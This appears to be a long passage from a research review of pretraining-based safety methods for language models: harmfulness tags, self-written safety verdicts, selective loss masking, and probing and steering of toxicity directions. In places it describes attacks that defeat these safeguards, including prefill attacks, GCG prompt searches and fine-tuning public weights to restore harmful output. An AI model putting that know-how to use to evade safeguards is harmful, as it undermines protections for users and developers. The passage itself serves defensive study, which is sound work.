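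SafeLM generates text with Safe Beam Search, which uses this estimate. Ordinary beam search keeps several partial replies, extends each with its most likely next tokens, and keeps the most probable results. Before choosing which results to keep, Safe Beam Search checks how likely the tag is to come next after each one and discards the half with the highest tag probabilities. If the moderation assistant had begun a reply with "You are an", the extension "idiot" should raise the tag's probability more than "experienced member", so the search would tend to drop "idiot".

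The procedure is slower than ordinary beam search because it needs an extra prediction for every candidate, including those it discards. It always discards half of them, even if all are harmless or all are harmful. The random placement of tags also creates a problem that grows with the length of a reply. In training, an unsafe passage of 100 tokens would have about a 0.6 percent chance of containing no tags. A model that had learned this pattern perfectly would therefore treat a long stretch without tags as strong evidence of safety, even when its own words were becoming dangerous. SafeLM evidently does not follow the pattern that closely, since the search still helps, but a better predictor might.

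### How much of the improvement comes from the tag?

Maini and colleagues' headline result is that their whole framework, of which tagging is one part, reduced the attack success rate from 38.8 to 8.4 percent. They measured this after fine-tuning the finished models on school mathematics problems. Even harmless fine-tuning like this can weaken a model's refusals. Before that step, all of their instruction-tuned models refused harmful requests about equally well.

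They added the components one at a time:

| Training | Attack success rate after mathematics fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Unmodified web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a safety score of 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten unsafe text added | 33.6% |
| With refusals added | 25.1% |
| With moral lessons added | 20.0% |
| With the harmfulness tag added | about 8% |
| Ordinary pretraining, tag only in instruction fine-tuning | about 30% |

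By this count, the tag accounts for a little over a third of the total reduction and more than halves the rate that remains after the other components are applied. This is an incomplete test of the tag, because Maini and colleagues report no model that had the tag without the rewritten text, refusals and moral lessons. The tag might reduce harmful output more on its own, because there would be more to prevent, or less if it depends on the other material.

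The last step also doesn't isolate the effect of the token, because the tagged model saw some tagged examples in instruction fine-tuning too. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) later found that the tag is much less effective without Safe Beam Search. An operator who runs the model with ordinary decoding should therefore expect a smaller reduction in harmful output than the table suggests.

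Maini and colleagues use the 8 and 30 percent figures to argue that tagging has to happen in pretraining. But they say the 30 percent model had "standard pretraining", which suggests that it also lacked the framework's other three components. If so, the gap reflects the effect of those components as well as early tagging. The closest comparison for the 30 percent model would then be the 38.8 percent in the first row, and tagging only in fine-tuning would have removed about nine percentage points.

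Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on timing in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* They reran the framework with different starting points and found that Safe Beam Search worked best when tagging began at the start of pretraining. Starting early also made models using the search slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests. A judge model from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, decided whether each attack had succeeded. Because the classifiers that labelled the data did not also grade the results, the evaluation is less circular than Korbak and colleagues'.

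### Verdicts that the model writes itself

Li and colleagues object to SafeLM's random placement because a tag can appear before the unsafe words it is meant to mark. Their method, Safety Reflection Pretraining, puts a written verdict after every segment of up to about 100 words. The verdict is either "Safe" or "Unsafe", and an unsafe verdict also names a category, such as violence, and comes before the token that ends a text. A small classifier, Qwen3Guard, supplies the verdicts for training. In use, the model writes them itself, first on the user's request and then on each segment of its reply, and stops after any unsafe verdict.

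Unlike a control token, a verdict comes after the text it describes, so the model learns to write "You are an idiot" as it would in ordinary training, and then learns to condemn it. The protection depends on the model recognizing harmful text it has already written. This could be too late for an insult, because a user who sees each word as it appears will have read the insult before the model writes the verdict. To prevent this, an operator would have to hold back each segment until the model had approved it. Verdicts are better suited to long instructions for causing harm, since stopping after the first 100 words could still prevent most of the damage.

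Li and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of educational web text with these verdicts, and compared it with an otherwise similar model trained on them only in post-training. The first model caught 91 percent of unsafe responses, compared with 80 percent for the second. But about 5 in every 100 responses it flagged were false alarms, compared with about 2 for the second. For a moderation assistant, the higher catch rate is probably worth the extra false alarms.

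The verdicts also made attacks less successful. In one kind of attack, the attacker writes the start of the model's reply, such as "Sure, here is", and lets the model continue. This often works on a model that has only learned to begin with a refusal, but a model with regular verdicts can still stop later. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, Li and colleagues' model fulfilled 7 percent of harmful requests, compared with over 75 percent for an ordinary safety-trained model and for SafeLM, and over 60 percent for SafeLM with Safe Beam Search. SafeLM's training data and post-training also differed, so the comparison does not show how much better verdicts are than tags.

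These results depend on the developer controlling both fine-tuning and use. Li and colleagues mixed about 30 of each model's original training examples into the attacker's data, and they made their own model begin every reply with a verdict. Without these precautions, the attack success rate against their model rose from 0 to 20.75 percent after harmless fine-tuning and from 7 to 79.5 percent after harmful fine-tuning. Anyone who downloads the weights can omit both precautions, so the method offers almost no protection against a determined user of a public model.

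Another experiment used an artificial world of drugs and their effects to separate the effect of verdicts from the effect of the data. Models had to answer medical questions but refuse to name a drug that would cause a given harm. Filtering out every statement that went from a harm to a drug that causes it did not make the models safe, because they could still learn that drug B leads to heart failure and reverse the fact when asked how to cause heart failure. Attackers who supplied the start of the reply succeeded 30.6 percent of the time, and harmless fine-tuning raised the rate to 43.2 percent.

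Adding verdicts to the same filtered text reduced those rates to 7.6 and 2.2 percent, with no loss of accuracy on safe questions. Removing every mention of harmful effects also stopped nearly all the attacks, but accuracy fell from 73 to 54 percent. The first result is the cleanest evidence for verdicts, because the two sets of training text differed only in whether they included them. It supports adding verdicts to a filtered corpus but does not test whether a developer should keep the dangerous statements.

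Li and colleagues repeated the main comparison on real text with models from 135 million to 4 billion parameters. At every size, the models that saw verdicts throughout pretraining had the lowest attack success rates. But the models that saw verdicts only in post-training became much better at recognising unsafe text as size increased, and the gap narrowed. Four billion parameters is small for a commercial model, so tagging an entire pretraining corpus may help less at the sizes developers deploy. Li and colleagues suggest that adding verdicts only to the later part of pretraining might preserve much of the benefit with less tagging.

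## Can a model learn from harmful text it is never trained to predict?

Models trained with control tokens, harmfulness tags or written verdicts still learn to predict some of the insults in their training data. Wang and colleagues' method, Selective Loss to Understand but Not Generate (SLUNG), keeps the insults in the text the model reads but doesn't train the model to predict them. In the main experiment, models trained this way recognised toxic comments better than a model trained normally on the same text, and wrote less toxic text.

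### Two losses for harmful tokens

A classifier first gives every token $x_i$ a label $l_i$, which is 1 for high-risk text and 0 for low-risk text. The classifier usually scores a whole sentence, and each token takes its sentence's label. The loss for a document of $n$ tokens is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta, x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big[ \mathbb{1}_{[l_i=0]} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i}) + \mathbb{1}_{[l_i=1]}\, f_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i}) \Big].$$

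The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition beside it holds and 0 otherwise, so low-risk tokens get the ordinary loss and high-risk tokens get whatever the developer chooses for $f_\theta$. Wang and colleagues tried two choices:

- Masked SLUNG sets $f_\theta = 0$, so high-risk tokens add nothing to the loss.
- Unlikelihood SLUNG sets $f_\theta = \log(1 - p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i}))$, so the loss rises as the model makes a high-risk token more probable.

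Suppose the model gives "idiot" a probability of 0.99 after "You are an". The ordinary loss on that token is 0.01, the masked loss is zero and the unlikelihood loss is 4.6. At a probability of 0.01, the ordinary loss is 4.6 and the unlikelihood loss is 0.01.

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) introduced the unlikelihood loss in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* to stop language models from repeating themselves. Without it, when their model always chose the most probable next word, 43 percent of the short word sequences in its output were repeats, compared with 0.5 percent in human writing. They penalised words already in the context while still rewarding the model for predicting the correct next word. In SLUNG, the penalised word is the next word in the document, so the loss at that position does not reward the model for predicting any particular word instead.

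This matters because the probability taken from "idiot" goes to other words. Training moves the model's scores along the gradient, which raises every other word's score in proportion to that word's current probability. If "imbecile" is the second most likely word after "You are an", penalising "idiot" will raise "imbecile" more than "expert". The penalty also weakens as "idiot" becomes less likely, because its push against the word is proportional to the word's probability. The push is fifty times stronger at a probability of 0.5 than at 0.01.

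### How an unscored insult still shapes the model

In the forum thread, the comment "You are an idiot" carries the high-risk label and the moderator's note, "Removed for personal attack", the low-risk one. With masking, training goes as follows:

1. The model reads "You are an" and assigns probabilities to the next token. The loss ignores them, however likely or unlikely "idiot" was.
2. The model reads "idiot" and computes a hidden state for it, a list of numbers that represents the word in its context.
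3. The model reads "Removed for" and predicts the next word. Through attention, the mechanism that lets each position draw on earlier ones, it uses the hidden state of "idiot". If it favours "spam" over "personal", the loss is high.
4. Training traces the error back through attention to the weights that produced the hidden state of "idiot", and adjusts them so that the state becomes more useful for predicting "personal attack".

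The model therefore learns to represent the insult even though it is never trained to predict it. But it learns from the insult only to the extent that later low-risk text in the same document depends on it. A reply about last night's football would teach it little, and a page of unbroken abuse would teach it nothing, because the page has no low-risk text to predict. The method suits forum threads well, since people respond to abuse in them, but would suit a weapon-making manual badly, since nearly every sentence is high-risk.

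Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, distinguish a token's target role, in which the model is trained to predict it, from its context role, in which it informs later predictions. Their experiments show how much the context role matters. They replaced about 10 percent of the tokens in a corpus with plausible but wrong ones, which made models worse at predicting clean text. Removing the loss on the wrong tokens did not reduce the damage. The GPT-2 model trained this way did slightly worse than the one trained with the full loss, though it also had about a tenth fewer prediction targets. Keeping the loss and marking the wrong tokens in the input, so that later predictions could take the marks into account, undid about 40 percent of the damage.

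This supports Wang and colleagues' premise that a model still learns from text it is not trained to predict, but it also points to a risk. If a masked passage claims that some group carries disease, and the harmless sentences after it treat the claim as true, the model can learn to do the same. Masking avoids training the model to write the passage but does not train it to distrust the claim.

### What a zero loss does to the probability of an insult

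The probability of "idiot" tends to fall even when the loss on it is zero, because the probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to one. Each time training makes "expert" more likely after "You are an", some of the added probability comes from "idiot".

Let $q(x \mid c)$ be how often token $x$ follows context $c$ in the corpus, and let $s(x, c)$ be the share of those occurrences with the low-risk label. The probabilities that minimise the masked loss are

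$$p^*(x \mid c) = \frac{q(x \mid c)\, s(x, c)}{\sum_{x'} q(x' \mid c)\, s(x', c)}.$$

Suppose "You are an" appears 100 times in the corpus, followed by "idiot" 60 times, "expert" 30 times and "admin" 10 times. An ordinary model would learn probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the classifier catches every insult, a masked model learns only from the other 40 cases, and its probabilities become 0, 0.75 and 0.25. Conditional training aims for much the same probabilities after the good token, but a masked model needs no such token from the operator and does not learn a separate distribution for insults.

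The formula can also be used to calculate the effect of missed labels. If the classifier misses a fifth of the insults, 12 of them keep the ordinary loss, and the masked model gives "idiot" a probability of 12 in 52, or 23 percent.

The formula is also undefined in some contexts. Halfway through a long insult, every continuation in the corpus may carry the high-risk label, making both the numerator and the denominator zero. The masked loss does not constrain the model there, so its predictions depend on what it learned from other text. The unlikelihood loss still applies, but it lowers the probability only of the words that appeared.

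### The toxicity experiment

Wang and colleagues tested both versions on OLMo 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. They chose it because its developers had heavily filtered its training corpus, Dolma, for toxicity, so most of what it learned about abuse would come from the experiment. They took a version saved shortly before the end of pretraining and repeated the last 1,020 training steps, about 4 billion tokens, after replacing some of the documents with Reddit discussions that had failed Dolma's toxicity filter. These discussions made up about 212 million tokens, or 5 percent of the total.

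A sentence classifier sorted the Reddit text into 97 million harmless tokens, with scores below 0.0001, 34 million definitely toxic ones, with scores above 0.99, and 81 million possibly toxic ones in between. The models differed in how they treated each group:

| Model | Harmless Reddit text | Possibly toxic | Definitely toxic | Perplexity on new harmless Reddit text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control (original OLMo 1B) | Absent | Absent | Absent | 18.78 |
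| Low-risk baseline | Ordinary loss | Absent | Absent | 17.19 |
| Toxic baseline | Ordinary loss | Ordinary loss | Ordinary loss | 17.41 |
| Masked SLUNG | Ordinary loss | No loss | No loss | 17.14 |
| Unlikelihood SLUNG | Ordinary loss | Ordinary loss | Unlikelihood loss | 17.91 |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 17 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 17 equally likely tokens. Each row averages three training runs with different data orderings and selections of toxic text, except the control, which is a single existing model.

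Wang and colleagues measured generation by having each model continue 2,000 openings from RealToxicityPrompts and scoring the continuations with Perspective. They measured understanding by training linear probes, simple classifiers that take a model's hidden states as input, to separate toxic from harmless comments in CivilComments, a collection of online comments with human ratings. They trained each probe on 8,000 examples and tested it on 2,000 new ones. A probe's score was the probability that it would rank a random toxic comment above a random harmless one.

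The toxic baseline wrote much more toxic text than any other model. The control wrote the least but scored worst on understanding. Both SLUNG models scored higher on understanding than the toxic baseline, and no other model beat either of them on one measure without doing worse on the other.

The low-risk baseline is the most informative comparison for masked SLUNG. Both models learned to predict the same kind of harmless Reddit sentences, but only the masked model could see the toxic sentences around them. The low-risk baseline understood toxicity no better than the control, so the masked model's improvement seems to come from reading the toxic sentences and not from training on more Reddit text.

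It is harder to explain why SLUNG models also understood toxicity better than the toxic baseline, which saw the same insults and was trained to predict them. This may be because a SLUNG model's hidden states in the middle of an insult don't have to help predict the next abusive word, which leaves more room for information about the preceding text. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

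The SLUNG paper describes the method as improving understanding without increasing toxic output. That is a little too strong, because the control model, which had seen none of the Reddit text, wrote the least toxic text. In the paper's tests, each model always chose its most probable next token. A model that gave "idiot" a probability of 0.4 and "expert" 0.5 would always write "expert" in such a test, but it would often write "idiot" for a user whose software samples from the probabilities. Welbl and colleagues sampled 25 continuations per prompt in their filtering study, and doing the same here would have been a more demanding test.

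Unlike Korbak and colleagues, though, they used different classifiers to label the training text and to grade the output.

### What the penalty costs, and what happens with more toxic text

None of the methods made OLMo noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text from Dolma, where every retrained model had a perplexity of 10.82 or 10.83. Compared with the control, masked SLUNG lowered perplexity on harmless Reddit text by 1.64, but unlikelihood SLUNG lowered it by only 0.87.

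Unlikelihood SLUNG and the toxic baseline differ only in how they were trained on the 34 million definitely toxic tokens, which make up less than 1 percent of the training text. Penalising the model for predicting those tokens, instead of training it to predict them, raised perplexity on harmless posts from 17.41 to 17.91. People on Reddit insult each other in much the same style as they talk about anything else, so penalising the insults also discourages that style. A moderation assistant trained this way might sound stilted to the forum's members.

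False alarms also do more harm with the unlikelihood loss. If the classifier flags a civil remark, masking removes one chance for the model to learn from it, whereas the unlikelihood loss trains the model not to say it. When Wang and colleagues penalised the possibly toxic sentences as well, performance fell slightly, so they gave those sentences the ordinary loss. Because false alarms do less harm with masking, they could set a very cautious threshold, and they masked everything that scored above 0.0001. This probably includes many civil sentences in African-American English, which the masked model would still read but get less practice in writing.

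Wang and colleagues ran a shorter experiment to test whether the benefits grow with the amount of toxic text. They trained models on 1 billion tokens, including 20 to 320 million from toxic Reddit text. More toxic text improved understanding in both the toxic baseline and masked SLUNG, but it increased toxic output much less in the masked model. Unlikelihood SLUNG did about as well as masking when there was little toxic text, but worse when there was a lot. They ran each setting only once, so the general trend is more reliable than any single result.

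After instruction tuning on 150,000 examples of instructions and answers, every model's understanding of toxicity improved, and the two SLUNG versions still had the best combinations of high understanding and low toxicity. The examples came from a general collection, so we can infer little from the result about deliberate attempts to make the model abusive.

### Authors the model knows but does not name

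Toxicity is a matter of degree, so Wang and colleagues also tested SLUNG on something easy to count. They taught OLMo 1B facts about fictional people without training it to write their names. The names stood in for copyrighted text that a model should know about but not reproduce. The people came from *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), which had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each, to test methods for making models forget.

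Wang and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo on the answers alone and labelled the invented authors' names as high-risk. They then asked the model the questions and counted how many responses contained any of these authors' first or last names. They used GPT-4o to judge whether the responses were correct.

| Model | Responses with a name | Fully correct | At least partly correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B, no fine-tuning | 57.5% | 3.5% | 15.5% |
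| Direct training | 34.3% | 28.2% | 51.4% |
| Masked SLUNG | 4.1% | 20.8% | 44.0% |
| Unlikelihood SLUNG | 1.5% | 22.3% | 43.6% |

In the first row, the model that had never encountered these authors named them more often than any other model because it copied their names from the questions. The prompt used to generate the dataset instructed GPT-4 to include the author's full name in every question. For example, when asked what reviews critics had given Jaime Vasquez, the untrained model replied that Jaime Vasquez had 4.5 out of 5 stars.

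The masked model lost this habit although its loss did not penalise names. When asked what Roshni Rahman is best known for, it began "She is best known for writing books". This may be because, under the formula for the masked loss, the opening of a training answer contributed no loss if it was a name, so the model learned how to begin only from answers that opened in some other way.

Both versions of SLUNG gave fewer fully correct answers than direct training, about a quarter fewer with masking and a fifth fewer with the unlikelihood loss. In training, the facts usually followed the author's name in the same answer. When the trained model writes "she" instead, it has to connect the facts to a name in the question, and it never trained on questions. This may explain some of the lost accuracy.

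The experiment is good evidence that a model can use a fact about a person without repeating their name. It is weaker evidence about whether the model could produce a name the user didn't supply. A question such as "Who wrote *The Guilt Closet*?" would test that directly, but the dataset's design makes such questions rare.

### Can the model still write the text?

Wang and colleagues say they want a model that understands high-risk text "without being able to generate it". Their two experiments show that the model seldom produces such text when nobody is trying very hard to make it do so, but neither shows that it is unable to.

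The best evidence that loss masking stops a model from learning to produce a text comes from text it could not easily have learned elsewhere. Kosireddy and Lucas (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Loss Masking to Selectively Prevent Memorization*, added an invented email signature, with an address and telephone number, to 100 messages in a corpus of company email and fine-tuned a small GPT-2 model on it. Prompted with the beginning of the signature, the model completed it in all 100 attempts after ordinary training and in none after training with loss masking. Prompted with only a blank space, the ordinary model still wrote the whole signature 47 percent of the time, and the masked model never did. They sampled from the model's probabilities because always taking the most probable token can hide what a model has memorised.

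A model can assemble an insult, unlike a telephone number, from words it learned in harmless sentences. OLMo had also nearly finished pretraining before the experiment began, so it surely already knew the word "idiot". Masking can keep later insults from reinforcing that knowledge, but it cannot remove it. Wang and colleagues accept that a proper test would require applying SLUNG from the start of pretraining, with control over all the data.

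Even a few missed labels could undermine the method, because a model may memorise text after only a few repetitions. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to rewrite emails, some of which ended in a secret four-digit code. When the code was not visible in the unscored input and the model had to predict it, many codes in one experiment could be recovered after appearing four times in training. The number of repetitions needed depended heavily on the rest of the training data. When every code appeared only two or four times, the signs of memorisation were much weaker.

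When the input already showed the code, the models learned to copy it and usually could not recall it once it was removed from the input, even after many repetitions. This is encouraging for a thread in which the moderator's note quotes the insult and the classifier misses the quotation, because the model would mostly learn to copy an insult already in its input. A moderation assistant needs some of that ability to explain its decisions, but a user could exploit it by pasting in abuse and asking the model to repeat it.

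A hostile user could also exploit contexts where the masked loss provides no training signal, for example by writing the first half of an insult and letting the model finish it. RealToxicityPrompts tests this weakness to some extent because its prompts are the openings of sentences, but they were not designed to defeat this particular model. Korbak and colleagues' automated search for bad prompts would be a better test. A model trained with unlikelihood loss withstood that search better than one trained with control tokens, which is promising for unlikelihood SLUNG but is not evidence about masking.

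Wang and colleagues object to control tokens. Their method, SLUNG, leaves no bad token for an attacker to recover, which should make it safer for models with public weights. However, they did not train a model with control tokens for comparison or attack any of their own models, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) measured how well masking resists fine-tuning, the most direct attack on a public model. They trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters with no loss on medical tokens, a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge, and then fine-tuned them on medical papers until they matched a normally trained model. At the largest size, the masked model needed three times as much fine-tuning text as a model that had learned medicine normally and then gone through RMU, a leading unlearning method. A model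 that never saw the medical tokens needed 13 times as much.

Masking therefore makes an attacker's job harder, but reading the text still helps the model learn to write it later. The same attack would probably need far less data to make a moderation assistant trained with masking abusive, because rudeness doesn't depend on precise facts the way medical knowledge does.

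## How do these models represent harmful content internally?

Two models can write equally few insults even if one has learned very little about abuse and the other readily recognises it but has learned not to produce it. Researchers examine the models' activations at each layer to tell these cases apart.

### Features as directions

An activation of 1,000 numbers is a point in a space of 1,000 dimensions. According to the linear representation hypothesis, many of the properties a model represents, such as whether a comment is abusive, correspond to directions in that space. The more abusive the comment, the further its activation lies in that direction. If $h$ is the activation and $v$ is a vector of length 1 in that direction, the dot product $v \cdot h$ measures how far along it the activation lies. A linear probe learns such a direction from labelled examples. The hypothesis is an approximation,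 and *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) points to research on features that don't fit on a single line.

Steering uses a direction to change what the model writes. As the model generates each token, the operator's software subtracts a multiple of the direction from the activation, and the model continues from the result:

$$h' = h - c\,v.$$

The number $c$ sets the strength, and the weights stay the same.

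A space of 1,000 dimensions can hold only 1,000 directions at right angles, and a language model represents far more properties than that. Some of the directions it uses for these properties must therefore overlap, which researchers call superposition. Two overlapping features are entangled, meaning that subtracting one also changes the other.

Suppose an activation has just two numbers. The direction for informal language is $u = (1, 0)$ and the direction for abuse is $v = (0.8, 0.6)$. Their overlap is $u \cdot v = 0.8$, perhaps because most of the abuse in the training data was informal. A friendly, informal comment has the activation $(5, 0)$. Adding four units of abuse gives $(5, 0) + 4 \times (0.8, 0.6) = (8.2, 2.4)$. Steering with $c = 4$ subtracts $(3.2, 2.4)$ from whatever the model is processing:

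| Comment | Activation before | Activation after | Informality before | Informality after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informal and abusive | (8.2, 2.4) | (5, 0) | 8.2 | 5 |
| Informal and friendly | (5, 0) | (1.8, −2.4) | 5 | 1.8 |

Steering turns the abusive comment into the friendly one, as intended. But it also removes almost two thirds of the friendly comment's informality, even though that comment had no abuse to remove. A moderation assistant steered this way might sound stiff even when nobody had been rude. The loss of informality is $c\,(u \cdot v)$, so with an overlap of 0.1 the friendly comment would lose 0.4 instead of 3.2.

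Real steering vectors have side effects of this kind. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) split steering vectors for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model into two components. One component contributed little to the intended effect but caused 63 percent of the loss in the model's general usefulness.

### Does more toxic text make toxicity easier to remove?

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, argued that filtering makes this problem worse. A model that has seen little toxic text might squeeze toxicity into directions it mainly uses for other things, while a model that has seen more might give toxicity a cleaner direction of its own. They define the entanglement of feature $i$ as its largest overlap with any other feature:

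$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|.$$

Every $v$ has length 1, so the measure ranges from 0, for a feature at right angles to all the others, to 1, for one that points in the same or opposite direction as another. The measure uses the absolute value because steering along one direction also disturbs a feature that points the opposite way. In the forum example, the entanglement is 0.8.

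Li, Chen and colleagues first tested the idea on a toy transformer with four-dimensional activations. They trained it on sequences from three simple random processes, each with four distinct sequences, so it had to fit twelve features into four dimensions. However the model arranges them, at least one pair must overlap by 0.43 or more. The researchers made one process rarer than the others by varying amounts and trained the model ten times on each mixture. The rare features were the most entangled, and as their share of the data grew, their entanglement fell towards the average for the other features, about 0.8.

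In the toy experiment, extra data brought a neglected feature level with the rest. This may not apply to toxicity, because the toy sequences were unrelated, whereas abuse and informality often occur together on real forums. More examples containing both may not help a model separate them.

For a more realistic test, they trained versions of Olmo-1B from scratch on about 20 billion tokens of C4, plus enough 4chan text to make up 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 percent of the mixture. They kept the amount of clean C4 text the same in every version, and trained each version twice. As the share of 4chan text rose, the models got steadily better at judging whether a statement was toxic. Their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, stayed between 31.2 and 32.8 percent.

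They then steered the models with a method called inference-time intervention, which acts on attention heads, the components that draw information from earlier tokens:

1. Train a linear probe on each of the model's 384 heads to separate toxic from harmless statements in ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written remarks about 13 demographic groups.
2. Select 30 heads whose probes are accurate.
3. As the model writes, shift the activations of those heads away from toxicity, at a weak, medium or strong setting.

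Perspective scored the toxicity of outputs for prompts from ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts on a scale of 0 to 100. Li, Chen and colleagues used the loss on ordinary web text to measure any decline in general ability.

| Training data | Steering | Toxicity, ToxiGen | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| C4 only | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
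| C4 only | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| C4 only | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained on 4chan was clearly more toxic than the clean model. Weak steering made it less toxic than the clean model and barely increased the loss. Among steered models, toxicity was lowest when 4chan made up ten percent of the training data. It rose again at higher percentages but stayed below the clean model's.

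The 4chan model's advantage is much larger on ToxiGen, perhaps because the probes were trained on ToxiGen statements. On RealToxicityPrompts, the advantage nearly disappears as steering gets stronger. The 4chan model scored 14.3 at a loss of 2.85, and the clean model scored 13.3 at a loss of 2.88, so a developer willing to accept a loss that high could get a similar result without any 4chan text.

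Strong steering also raised the 4chan model's loss by 0.61, compared with 0.28 for the clean model. Its perplexity rose from about 14 to 25, so it became much worse at predicting ordinary text. This fits the entanglement explanation poorly, because if toxicity had a cleaner direction in the 4chan model, steering should have done less harm to everything else. The same setting may have steered the 4chan model more strongly, since its toxicity also fell further.

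### From probe accuracy to entanglement

Li, Chen and colleagues measured entanglement only in the toy model. For Olmo, they instead compared probe accuracy between the model trained on C4 alone and the one trained on 25 percent 4chan. Averaged over all heads, accuracy was about one percentage point higher in the second model. This difference is small, but the second model also had more heads with very accurate probes, and steering needs only 30 good ones.

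A probe can be accurate even when entanglement is high. In the two-dimensional example, a probe that uses only the second number gives 2.4 for the abusive comment and 0 for the friendly one. It separates the two perfectly, even though abuse and informality overlap by 0.8. So the Olmo results are good evidence that toxic training text makes toxicity easier to detect, but only indirect evidence that it gives toxicity a less entangled direction.

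They also listed the 50 vocabulary items closest to each model's toxicity direction. They counted about 6 toxic items for the clean model and 11 for the 4chan model. But the clean model's list also includes "Gay", and the 4chan model's list includes "Jew" and "Jews". Steering away from these directions could make a model less likely to mention gay people or Jews at all, much as toxicity filters remove harmless text about them.

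Toxic pretraining text also helped methods that do not involve steering. DPO trains a finished model on pairs of better and worse answers. After DPO, the clean model scored 29.7 on RealToxicityPrompts and the 10 percent model scored 13.0, with losses of 2.71 and 2.73. The 10 percent model was slightly less toxic after DPO than with medium steering, and its loss increased much less. This may be the more useful result for a developer, because DPO is already common in post-training. With ordinary fine-tuning on examples, the benefit was only about two points.

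The comparison also included models trained with the plain-English labels that Prabhumoye and colleagues had tested. These models scored 19.0 on ToxiGen but 30.1 on RealToxicityPrompts, barely below the clean model's 31.2. Li, Chen and colleagues don't say whether these models trained on any 4chan text. If they trained only on C4, little of their training text was toxic, so the small improvement on RealToxicityPrompts may not be evidence against labels.

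Deliberate attacks were harder to stop. GCG is an automated search for a string of tokens that makes a model comply with a harmful request. Without steering, it succeeded on at least 80 percent of 200 requests against each model. Strong steering cut this to 46 percent for the clean model and 38.5 percent for the 4chan model. That difference of 15 requests could be chance. Some attacks on the 4chan model may also have failed because strong steering had damaged its ability to write.

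### When safety training starts

Li, Chen and colleagues trained their models on toxic text without tagging it as toxic. Sam and colleagues trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens and introduced the *Safety Pretraining* interventions, which include a harmfulness tag, after 0, 20 or 60 percent of pretraining. They trained another model only on safe text, without the interventions. Most of their results show the interventions' combined effect rather than the effect of the tag alone.

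The best starting point depended on how the model generated text and on what happened to it after pretraining:

| Test | Safest start with ordinary sampling | Safest start with Safe Beam Search |
|---|---|---|
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After further fine-tuning on mathematics | About 20% | 0% |
| Under GCG attack | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

With ordinary sampling, the base model trained without the interventions was the least safe. Sam and colleagues suggest that training on general, safe text before the interventions begin may make their effect last longer. As in Korbak and colleagues' timing experiment, the models that started the interventions early probably also saw more of the special text in total.

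Safety text can also help when it comes at the end of pretraining. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared models that ended pretraining on 500 million tokens of either web text or safety text. The safety text reduced the later drop in refusals from 51 to 36 on one set of unsafe requests. A single pass through 219 million tokens did as well on that set.

Sam and colleagues also trained probes on their models' activations at the last token of a passage, using 500 safe and 500 unsafe examples labelled by GPT-4o-mini. Without the tag, starting the interventions earlier made safe and unsafe passages slightly easier to separate. With the tag, starting earlier helped more, and separation was best when the interventions began at the start of pretraining. This comparison does help isolate the tag's effect, since it includes models trained with only the other interventions.

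Training a model to predict the tag comes close to training it to pass the linear probe test in the last layer, so the result there is less surprising than it sounds. To work out the tag's probability, the model takes the dot product of its final activation with a fixed vector for the tag, which is almost the same calculation as the probe's. But Sam and colleagues found similar trends in the first and middle layers, which suggests that tagging also affects how the model processes the text in earlier layers.

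The models with the cleanest separation were not always the safest. The models that started at 0 percent had the best probe scores, but under ordinary sampling the 20 percent models were safer after mathematics fine-tuning. Models that started later were also safer than the 0 percent models under GCG attack with Safe Beam Search. Better separation should usually help Safe Beam Search, which relies on the model's estimate of harm, but ordinary sampling does not directly use that estimate.

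### Reading a property is not the same as using it

A successful probe shows that a simple classifier can extract information about harm from a model's activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, warns that the classifier may be detecting something only correlated with the target property, and that later layers may never use that property.

Probes for harmful requests are prone to detecting features that correlate with harm rather than harm itself. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that probes trained on base models remained about as accurate on fine-tuned versions of the same models. But on a separate set of prompts, the probes flagged 29 to 42 percent of harmless requests that sounded harmful. Such a probe could flag a forum post asking how to kill a frozen program.

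Steering experiments can test whether a model uses a property. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that in one small model, a linear method could detect moderately well whether a number was even or odd, but steering along that direction had almost no effect on the answer. This was an exception: across 27 families of concepts, how well a concept could be detected had a correlation of 0.86 with the effect of steering. Detection is therefore a reasonable guide to where steering will work, but it does not prove that steering will work for a particular property.

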